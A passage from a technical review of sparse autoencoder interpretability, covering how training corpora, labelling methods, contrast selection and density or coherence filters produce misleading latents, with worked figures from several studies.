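A broader comparison used 73 SAEs for GPT-2 small. For each latent in one SAE, the researcher found the latent in another SAE with the most similar decoder vector, and counted a match if the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. The SAEs in the table had 12,288 latents each, and the ranges cover the pairs compared.

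| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Random start | 55–56% |
| Architecture (TopK, JumpReLU or BatchTopK) | 43–60% |
| Sparsity ($k$ of 16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of on each one.)

The Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections of text, were the most similar pair of corpora, but even they gave fewer matches (29%) than any of the other changes. RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, gave the fewest, at 6%. All these figures are probably too high, because several latents in one SAE could match the same latent in the other.

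The fair baseline for the 6% to 29% match rate on new text is the 55% rate when only the random start changed. The difference is large, but the 71% to 94% of latents without a match on new text aren't necessarily corpus artifacts, because nearly half had no match even when the text stayed the same. The SAEs may also have needed more training, since only about 70% of latents matched between SAEs trained on 100 million and 400 million tokens, although the loss had barely changed.

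The SAEs still reconstructed activations from other corpora reasonably well, so different sets of atoms can evidently cover much the same space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that an SAE trained on just 5 million tokens recovered much of the performance of one trained on 500 million, but that good performance didn't guarantee the same features would reappear in another SAE. The frequency argument may partly explain this. Losing the rare concept in the licence example would raise the loss by only 0.00002, so a dictionary can lack thousands of such concepts and still score well.

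### A dictionary trained on medical questions

If broad text leaves too few latents for a specialised subject, training only on that subject should help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). On medical text, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the public Gemma Scope SAEs at every level of sparsity.

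The latents were also more specific to medicine. O'Neill and colleagues list some for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word *often*, the articles *a* and *an*, and forms of *get*. The Gemma Scope latents do little to explain how a model reasons about a diagnosis, though they are not artifacts.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for missing atoms by trying to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the model's activations with a linear map. They could predict more of the error for Gemma Scope than for the medical SAEs. If an SAE has no atom for a direction in the model, the part of the activation along that direction stays in the error, where a linear map can recover it. The result is consistent with Gemma Scope lacking some medical atoms, although the test doesn't identify them.

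It is hard to attribute the full improvement to the text, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't train an SAE on broad text with their own recipe. Differences between their training method and Gemma Scope's could have contributed. In the Qwen comparison, which used identical recipes, training on the right kind of text improved the result by only about six percentage points.

A specialised corpus has its own skew. About 94% of the 195,000 examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues gave all examples a uniform structure so that the SAE would need fewer latents for formatting, but this can't remove the exam writers' habits. One of the clinically relevant latents they list responds to words that mark exceptions and inclusions. It might be useful for hospital records, but it would be especially useful in a corpus where many questions ask which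 option doesn't apply. Training the same SAE on clinical notes would show whether the latent depends on the exam format.

### Text that the model wrote itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to train SAEs without outside text. They suspected that some latents arise because researchers train SAEs on text that the model never learned to handle, so these latents describe the text more than the model. The concern is reasonable, since even networks with random weights can yield latents that seem interpretable. Cho and colleagues gave each model only the start-of-text marker and had it generate about 100 million tokens. They trained TopK SAEs on this text and compared them with SAEs trained on the Pile and on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages.

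Their main measure is the fake feature ratio. They fed each model a million tokens of random token sequences and counted the latents that were active on more than 10% of them. If $p_i^{\text{rand}}$ is the activation frequency of latent $i$ on these sequences and $n$ is the number of latents, the ratio is

$$\text{FFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[p_i^{\text{rand}} > 0.1\big].$$

The reported ratios are all below 0.6%. Multiplying them by the size of each dictionary gives the average number of "fake" latents per SAE:

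| Model | Latents in the SAE | Trained on the model's own text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 14 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14,336 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18,432 | 35 | 54 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 68 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18,432 | 100 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14,336 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 15,360 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67 |

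The model's own text gave the lowest count for five of the seven models, though its advantage over the Pile was small for Gemma and tiny for GPT-2 small. It didn't help the two Pythia models. Cho and colleagues think this is because Pythia's training data came only from the Pile, so the outside text already resembled it.

The ratio probably doesn't measure corpus artifacts. A latent that tracks a token's position can legitimately activate on random tokens, since random sequences have positions too. A TopK SAE also has to activate $k$ latents on every token, even in nonsense. But a latent that exists only because the corpus contains 5,000 copies of a licence would probably never activate on random tokens, so the ratio would count it as genuine. The ratio is closer to a count of dense latents on strange input, and Cho and colleagues didn't check whether the latents it flags are interpretable.

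Their results on stability were also mixed. They trained each SAE from two random starts, paired the latents one to one, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers, which are unlike the model's main training data. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text practically tied with two of the three collections. It had no advantage over web text. It gave fewer shared latents than both the Pile and FineWeb for all three Llama models and for Gemma, and came between them for GPT-2 small.

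A model's own writing is also an uneven sample of what the model can represent. Gemma's generated texts contained 93% of its vocabulary, but only 0.4% of it appeared as the first token. Cho and colleagues suggest that this narrow range of openings may explain the lower stability, and propose sampling more varied text. If a model seldom writes about a subject unprompted, an SAE trained on its writing will have as much trouble learning that subject as one trained on web pages that seldom mention it.

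Cho and colleagues used the SAEs' reconstructions to classify sentences. The SAEs trained on self-generated text gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons, including all six on whether a sentence is grammatical. Many of the differences were below one percentage point, so this is modest evidence that these SAEs preserved more useful information.

### Template tokens

Chat data contains an extreme form of boilerplate, the same few markers in every message that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. If an average turn has 200 tokens and five of them are markers, the markers make up 2.5% of the text, five times the licence's share in the earlier example. By the frequency argument, an SAE trained on chat should readily learn latents for the markers.

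In the chat SAE for Qwen, the three latents that contributed most to reconstructing the refusal direction were all active on template tokens. Two responded to the markers between a harmful request and a refusal, and one to the markers after a harmless instruction. A researcher who saw only which tokens activated them might delete all three as formatting, and so lose the dictionary's best latents for this direction.

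The markers are probably useful to the model because they come after the complete request, where it can collect what it has read before answering. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which uses dictionaries trained on two models at once, describes template tokens as frequent anchors for behaviour specific to chat models. The researchers' method for measuring the refusal direction also favoured such latents, because they took the activations at the last position of each prompt, where the chat format puts a marker.

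The researchers had put the web SAE's training text into the chat format, so it contained the same markers. This SAE's most important latent for the direction was also active on template tokens, but often at the end of a reply. The second most important responded to line breaks and sometimes to markers, often in text about chemistry. The two SAEs therefore differed more in which contexts their template-token latents could distinguish than in whether they had such latents.

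### Scanner effects in images of tissue

It is hard to find two texts with the same content but different sources. Pathologists can get much closer by preparing or scanning the same tissue in two ways. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences, called batch effects, are unrelated to disease. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) compared image patches from two hospitals and found that the distances between a model's vectors depended more on the hospital than on whether the tissue was cancerous. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in newer models, even after researchers standardise stain colours.

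Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, looked for these effects in the latents of an SAE. They used 8,141 pairs of aligned prostate tissue images, with one image in each pair from their standard protocol and one from a second protocol. A pathology model turned patches of each image into vectors, and an SAE with 3,840 latents reconstructed the vectors. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the protocol from the latents' average activity, and ranked the latents by their weight in the classifier. Since both images in a pair show corresponding tissue, a latent can't get a large weight just because one protocol included sicker patients.

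The highest-ranked latents usually responded to similar tissue under both protocols, though some also responded to the empty background. The protocols mainly changed how strongly these latents were active. A label such as "glandular tissue" could therefore be correct for a latent whose strength still depends on the scanner. Comparing paired images exposes this dependence, which reading the top examples would miss.

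Witte and colleagues next set the highest-ranked latents to zero and trained a classifier on images from the standard protocol to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. On the two protocols used to train the SAE, removing 256 latents raised the classifier's average AUC from 69.3% to 69.6%. On four other protocols, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 latents worked best, raising the average AUC from 60.9% to 62.2%. The original vectors, without any SAE, had reached 61.4%.

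These gains are small, and the larger one required discarding 91% of the dictionary. A classifier with only 340 inputs is less likely to overfit, so it might have improved even with poorly chosen latents. Witte and colleagues compared their choice with random removal on a different measure, based on whether neighbouring vectors share a diagnosis or a protocol. Their choice consistently helped on that measure, while random removal made little difference until about 1,000 latents were gone. For images of thinner tissue sections, none of the SAE versions matched the original vectors. Comparing two protocols identified latents that carry scanner information, but it did not find everything that changes when a laboratory prepares tissue differently.

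The scanner latents have a different cause from a licence latent that exists only because the SAE's trainers used a poor sample. The pathology model itself encodes the scanner, so training the SAE on a better corpus wouldn't remove that information from the model's vectors. The scanner latents mislead only when someone thinks they describe the tissue.

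## How artifacts come to be labelled as concepts

Labelling is the step at which the scanner latents can mislead. It involves choices, such as which examples a reader sees and which text they come from, and a bad choice can give a convincing name to an atom that represents something else or nothing at all.

### What twenty examples leave out

Suppose an atom is active on 300,000 of a million tokens, and a researcher labels it from its 20 strongest activations, or one in 15,000 of its active tokens. If dates activate it most strongly but make up only 3,000 (1%) of those active tokens, all 20 examples will be dates, and the label "dates" will be wrong for the other 99%. Even if the average coefficient is 10 on dates and 1 on the other active tokens, dates account for only about 9% of the atom's total activation (30,000 / 327,000).

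For an atom that is active on only 100 tokens in a million, the same 20 examples would be a fifth of its activity, so the method is much safer for rare atoms. For the dense atom, a random sample of 20 active tokens would contain no dates about 80% of the time.

Whether a score exposes the mistake depends on which tokens the test uses. If it uses only the strongest activations, the "dates" label looks perfect. On 50 active and 50 inactive tokens drawn at random, the label would be right about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. In notes that Google DeepMind published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the common compromise of showing the labelling model examples from every band of activation strength, along with the top ones and some inactive ones.

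Tests that use whole passages also have trouble with dense atoms, because few passages leave such an atom inactive. If each token had an independent 30% chance of activating the atom, only about one 32-token passage in 90,000 would never activate it. Real activations cluster, so inactive passages would be more common than that, but they would still be unusual text. A label could then score well by describing what is odd about them.

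Duplicates in the corpus make top examples even less representative. The same passage in the same context always produces the same coefficients, so if the strongest activation occurs in a licence that appears 5,000 times in the corpus, all 20 examples may be copies of the same sentence.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Top examples can also mislead when they all come from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through an unmodified BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by one vector from the last layer and, for a given neuron, listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

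On Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random draws. The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences, but they differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

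The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, about the same rate as for neurons. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything in particular, so a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that an atom's direction is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could tell most of them apart easily. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each collection.
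- Sentences that lie close together in the space have similar content. The farthest sentences can be neighbours and share a topic that has nothing to do with the direction. The support for this is modest. A score for how closely the top sentences resembled true neighbours, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't.
- Some patterns are in the reader's imagination. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

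Unusual sentences also took up a large share of the lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers excluded these outliers.

Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across text collections. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent over five bands of a neuron's activation. A random ordering of the bands would pass this test one time in 60. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four collections. Four independent random orderings would all pass about once in 13 million, so the 1.9% is almost certainly not due to chance. But most trends that hold in one collection fail in at least one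 other.

An SAE latent is usually inactive on most text, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so the latent's examples should be more consistent. This advantage is smaller for dense latents. The label "Greta Van Fleet" for atom 7541 fits one text but not the next, much like the song-title pattern for neuron 221.

### Good scores for random networks

If random directions can look meaningful, a whole dictionary might too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings. Others had the models' initial weights. A language model explained 100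 latents from each SAE, then used the explanations to judge whether the tokens highlighted in test examples were the ones on which the latent was active.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. This suggests that the good scores come from latents for individual tokens. In the other random networks, the word *papers* enters as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn an easily explained latent for it.

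Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, but in the random ones it generally stayed low. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

An automatic label can make a latent that responds to a single token look like an abstract concept. The top examples for one latent in a random network are *Starkville*, *Stark Raving Solutions* and *Tony Stark*, and in each one it is active only on the token *Stark*. Its label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, so anyone who read only the label would think the network had an abstract concept of authority.

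In the current version of the paper, Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. An earlier version had the title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which is easy to read as a refutation of SAEs. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones, and their own measure of spread suggests that SAEs do find more.

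The overlap isn't universal either. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer models. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite that work, suggest that language differs because its concepts are already sparse in the input, so even a random network can pass that structure on.

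In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. A language model labelled 200 latents per SAE from up to 15 top examples each, then had to tell passages that activated each latent from passages that didn't. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 88% accurate with the restricted SAE and 90% accurate with an ordinary one.

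The restriction still lets a "near-random" decoder learn a great deal. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines where a latent is active and therefore what its label will be, was free to learn anything. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the scores depend on at least some of what an SAE learns. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

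*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images and text, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. An existing score for how specific latents are to a single concept barely distinguished the three, but scores based on matching latents to human annotations of the images were much lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations.

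### Averages that hide the frequent latents

A further problem lies in the averaging. Researchers usually report the mean score of a random sample of latents, which is weak evidence about the few dense ones. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent by its frequency. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and frequency $p_i$, the two averages are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, s_i .$$

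The uniform average is the expected score of a latent drawn at random from the dictionary. The weighted average is the expected score of an activation drawn at random from all the activity on the text, which is closer to what a researcher meets when looking at the active latents in a sentence. Take a toy dictionary with 1,000 latents:

| Latents | Number | Frequency of each | Score of each | Contribution to L0 |
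|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 990 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Dense | 10 | 30% | 0.2 | 3.00 |

The uniform average is (990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.893. The weighted average is (0.99 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 3.99 = 0.374. Deleting the ten dense latents would raise the uniform average by less than 0.01 but would raise the weighted one to 0.9.

Smith and colleagues give a more extreme hypothetical example, a dictionary in which almost all the latents represent specific pairs of adjacent tokens and the few others reconstruct everything else in the model's vectors. Its uniform average would be excellent, although the latents responsible for most of the reconstruction would be unreadable. On real SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all the designs became less interpretable as L0 increased.

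The weighted average is itself biased against dense latents that may be real but are hard to describe, such as atom 7541, because it gives their low scores high weight. It also shares the weaknesses of $p_i$, which counts faint activations as much as strong ones and depends on the text, so the same dictionary can get different weighted scores on chat and on web pages.

### Latents chosen by contrast

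Researchers looking for a particular concept seldom read thousands of labels. They collect one set of texts that has the concept and another that lacks it, and pick the latents whose activity differs most. A common measure of the difference is Cohen's $d$,

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{s_i},$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{-}$ are the average activations of latent $i$ in the two sets and $s_i$ is their pooled standard deviation. Nothing in this formula refers to the concept. A latent gets a high value if it responds to anything that differs between the sets, including punctuation, length and source.

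Smith and colleagues encountered this problem while looking for latents that detect harmful requests. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful request was an instruction, whereas the harmless set included questions. The sets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The question-mark latent itself was not faulty, but the label "harmless request" would have been an artifact of how the datasets differed.

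The SAE's readable latents exposed a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed it using only linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's activations), unless they had read the data themselves. But they point out that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the web text that most strongly activated a linear probe. SAEs are therefore a convenient way to debug a dataset, but not the only one.

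Length and format can produce a set of plausible latents. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts and kept the latents that individually separated the two groups. The separation between the groups scored 0.79 with the chosen latents and 0.005 with the full dictionary, where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones.

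The high-reward solutions were also longer than the others, with a median of 1,211 words against 453, and more of them contained a boxed final answer (99% against 69%). A classifier given only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had an end marker reached an AUC of 0.70. One that used word and phrase counts reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the latents mostly reflected whether a solution was complete, not how good its reasoning was. The score of 0.79 was also inflated, because they chose the latents for how well they separated the texts and then measured the separation on the same texts. The study is small, with single runs and only 500 training steps, and the AUC of 0.70 has a reported uncertainty of ±0.20.

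When a researcher represents each text by a latent's highest activation, a difference in length alone can make the latent appear to distinguish two groups of texts. For example, a latent active on a random 0.1% of tokens would be active somewhere in 70% of texts with 1,211 tokens but in only 36% of texts with 453. It would appear to represent something in the content of the longer texts, even though its activations are random.

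With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will also match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best identified properties such as sentiment, profession or news topic. In an SAE with a random, frozen encoder, that latent was 65% accurate, compared with 70% in a trained SAE and 50% for guessing.

### Testing "reasoning features"

Several research groups have used contrasts of this kind to find latents for reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested such latents directly. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$ between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They cut all texts into 64-token pieces so that length could not produce the contrast. For each latent, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activated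 it most into web text without reasoning.

In each combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became more active, counting small effects ($d$ of at least 0.2). Large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8) were less common, at 23% to 66% of latents in the 14 combinations in the paper's main table. Many "reasoning" latents are therefore largely token detectors, but a sizeable share are not.

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, proposed an explanation for each latent that did not respond, then tested whether the latent tracked reasoning. It tried to write text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half its maximum, and to paraphrase reasoning passages until the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 latents examined this way qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

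This standard is strict. The search could run for up to ten rounds and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind. The same model proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and interpreted the results. A search this extensive might also find exceptions for latents that most researchers accept. Testing the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues in the same way would help show how informative a failure is.

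The paper also gives a reason to expect such failures. Suppose every reasoning passage contains a cue such as *wait*, which adds a component of size 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total size of 1, but it varies from passage to passage and is spread over 100 directions, typically with about 0.1 in each. Even if the dictionary has an atom for every direction, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ removes any component smaller than 0.2 and shrinks the others by 0.2. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, while most of the other components disappear. Under the paper's formula, the dictionary recovers at most 5.4% of the other components' total squared size. Comparing texts with and without reasoning will then find the latent for *wait*.

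This is a simplified model of how an SAE encodes a vector, not of how it learns its atoms, and the researchers use it only to motivate their tests. If reasoning is spread over many directions, no single latent should track it, but the language model may still represent it. The researchers' negative result does not rule this out. They also leave open the possibility that some latents combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

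### Latents that don't transfer

A label that comes from one dataset may fail on another, even when the new examples weren't chosen to make it fail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They searched SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. They then tested the best latents on four other kinds of question, such as equations with or without an undefined variable and questions about the age of people who may or may not be famous.

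On SQuAD, the best latents at layer 31 reached about 80% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. Several latents did well on the equations dataset, and a few did well on the celebrity dataset and on one similar to SQuAD, but they did badly on yes/no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

The linear probe's accuracy also varied widely and was low on the celebrities. Part of the problem must therefore be the SQuAD examples, which cover only one way a question can be unanswerable. When Heindrich and colleagues searched at layer 20 using the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, they found good latents for those datasets, but these differed from the latents they had found using SQuAD. A researcher who had called the SQuAD latents "answerability" would have given them too general a name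 and missed other latents that fit it equally well.

Smith and colleagues removed question marks and other formatting differences from their data on harmful requests, and got a different result. A linear probe was almost perfect even on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). A probe built on about 20 SAE latents fit the training data equally well but did clearly worse on the new data. Here, the model's activations contained a direction that transferred well, but the chosen latents captured only part of it.

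## Detecting and removing artifacts in a trained dictionary

Many researchers work with a dictionary that someone else trained, so they can't prevent artifacts and have to filter them out afterwards. The filters measure different things, such as how often an atom is active or how the model behaves without it, and each misclassifies different atoms.

The harm from removing an atom by mistake depends on what "removing" means. A researcher studying newspaper articles can strike an atom from a list of candidate topics and leave the SAE intact. Deleting the atom from the SAE also removes its contribution to every reconstruction, which can be large for a dense atom.

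### Density cut-offs

The filter that needs the least computation drops atoms that are active more or less often than some limit. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues used such limits in *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topic models from SAE latents instead of words. They dropped latents that were active on more than 1% of the SAE's training data and latents that appeared in more than 90% of the documents under study. They also dropped latents whose descriptions concerned programming, mathematics, grammar, formatting or stop words. Roughly 8,600 to 8,750 of about 16,000 latents remained. Zheng and colleagues call this filtering crucial because their topic models did poorly without it. But they applied all three rules together, so the improvement isn't evidence for either frequency limit on its own.

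*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses SAE latents to study how features of a text affect its readers. It adapts these rules by lowering the document limit to 70% and adding a rule that excludes latents whose activation never varies.

A 1% limit is ten times stricter than the usual definition of a dense latent, and its effect depends on dictionary size. With an L0 of 80, the mean frequency is about 0.5% in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 0.06% in one of 131,072. A latent at the limit is therefore about twice as frequent as the average latent in the smaller dictionary and about 16 times as frequent in the larger one. The 2026 study applied the same limit to dictionaries of both sizes.

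How strict a document limit is depends on the length of the documents. If activations were scattered at random, a latent would have to be active on 5.6% of tokens to appear in 90% of texts with 40 tokens, the average length in one of Zheng and colleagues' collections. In their Wikipedia articles, which average 2,664 tokens, 0.09% would be enough. Real activations cluster, so the true figures are higher. The document rule probably removed very few latents, since the number that remained from any one SAE differed by at most seven between collections.

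A frequency limit can also remove only some of the latents that share a function. For example, a 10% limit would delete 21 of the 114 initial-letter latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B.

Low limits serve a different purpose, which is to exclude atoms with too few examples to judge. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes only latents with at least 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens. A latent that averages 15 samples would miss this limit by chance nearly half the time. The study also requires that at least 90% of a latent's examples still activate it after shortening. Together the two rules excluded 51% of latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 79% in those with about a million. The researchers warn that their filter may favour simpler features. It probably also excludes many of the rare concepts that are the main reason for training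 a large dictionary.

One can ignore a frequent latent's weak activations instead of deleting the latent. Zheng and colleagues counted a latent as present on a token only if its coefficient was above the 80th percentile of its nonzero values. For the first-position latent in GPT-2 small, this would reduce the frequency from 30% to 6%. Even if every first position passed the threshold, first positions would make up only about a quarter of the remaining activations, so the threshold helps but doesn't make the latent specific to first positions.

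A density limit cannot catch an artifact that fires at an ordinary frequency. For example, a latent that fires on a duplicated licence making up 0.5% of the corpus would pass both the 1% and the 10% limits.

### Coherence across the whole activation range

A coherence filter tests whether a single description fits the inputs that activate an atom. Arora and colleagues checked only whether an atom's nearest words resembled each other. For SAE latents, the test should include weak activations as well as strong ones.

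Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built this into a method for finding which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts and used L1-penalized regression to select latents that predict the outcome. For each selected latent, they showed a language model ten texts with high activation and ten with low but nonzero activation, and asked for a concept that separates them. They repeated this several times and kept the description with the highest F1 score on 100 texts of each kind. Because both groups activated the latent, the description had to explain how strongly it responds. This is useful for dense atoms, which are at least slightly active on most texts.

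Movva and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a description can mislead. Let $Z$ indicate whether a text activates the latent, $\hat{Z}$ whether it fits the description, and $Y$ the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't, and define $S(\hat{Z})$ in the same way. Then

$$\big|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\big| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

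Suppose a description has 90% precision and 90% recall. For a latent that is active in 1% of texts, the bound is about 0.10, so a description of a strongly predictive latent must also predict the outcome. For a latent that is active in 90% of texts, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because neither difference can exceed 1. A description that fitted every text would have 90% precision and 100% recall on such a latent. Movva and colleagues note that the denominator is usually close to 1 because their latents are rarely active. Passing a fixed F1 cut-off is therefore much weaker evidence for a dense latent than for a rare one.

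They then tested the finished descriptions on texts not used in the selection. On three real datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions were significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for the other methods they tried. Testing on held-out texts guards against descriptions that merely sound good, but a description can still pass by matching a quirk of the dataset that the held-out texts share.

Coherence tests wrongly reject atoms whose meaning changes with the text, such as atom 7541, and atoms that cover the nondescript side of an antipodal pair. They also miss cases where a latent fails to activate on a token it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE latent for tokens that begin with *S*. In one prompt, it was active on every such token except *short*. Its examples would still look coherent, because they would include only tokens on which it was active. The 2025 study that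 required 15 examples aimed to measure sensitivity, which means checking whether a latent is active on newly generated text similar to its examples. This can help find such gaps, but it would miss this one unless the new text contained *short*.

Zheng and colleagues applied a final coherence check to whole topics. They took the twelve highest-weighted latents in a topic, let a language model discard up to two that didn't fit, and kept ten. This can catch a wrong description that looks reasonable by itself. It also raises coherence scores by design, so they applied the same filter to the competing topic models.

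### Comparison with a background corpus

An atom can be coherent but uninformative about the texts under study because it is just as common everywhere else. Comparing the texts with a background corpus identifies these atoms. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* calls this kind of comparison between sets of texts "data diffing". It applies the method to chatbot outputs and finds that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models of the time.

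The choice of measure matters. Suppose latent A is active in 900 of 1,000 target documents and 850 of 1,000 background documents, while latent B is active in 60 of the target documents and 3 of the background documents.

| Measure | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in share | 5.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Odds ratio | 1.6 | 21 |
| Inverse document frequency | 0.16 | 5.8 |

Latent A activates on 900 of 1,000 target documents and 850 of 1,000 background documents, while latent B activates on 60 and 3. The two look almost equally typical of the target if we compare the difference in share, which is 5 percentage points for A and 5.7 for B. The odds ratio divides the odds that a target document activates the latent by the same odds for a background document. It is (900/100)/(850/150) ≈ 1.6 for A and (60/940)/(3/997) ≈ 21 for B. Inverse document frequency is the logarithm of the number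 of background documents divided by the number that contain the latent, so it is $\ln(1000/850)$ for A and $\ln(1000/3)$ for B. It uses only the background, so researchers normally multiply it by a measure of how common the latent is in the target. Multiplying by the share of target documents that contain the latent gives 0.15 for A and 0.35 for B.

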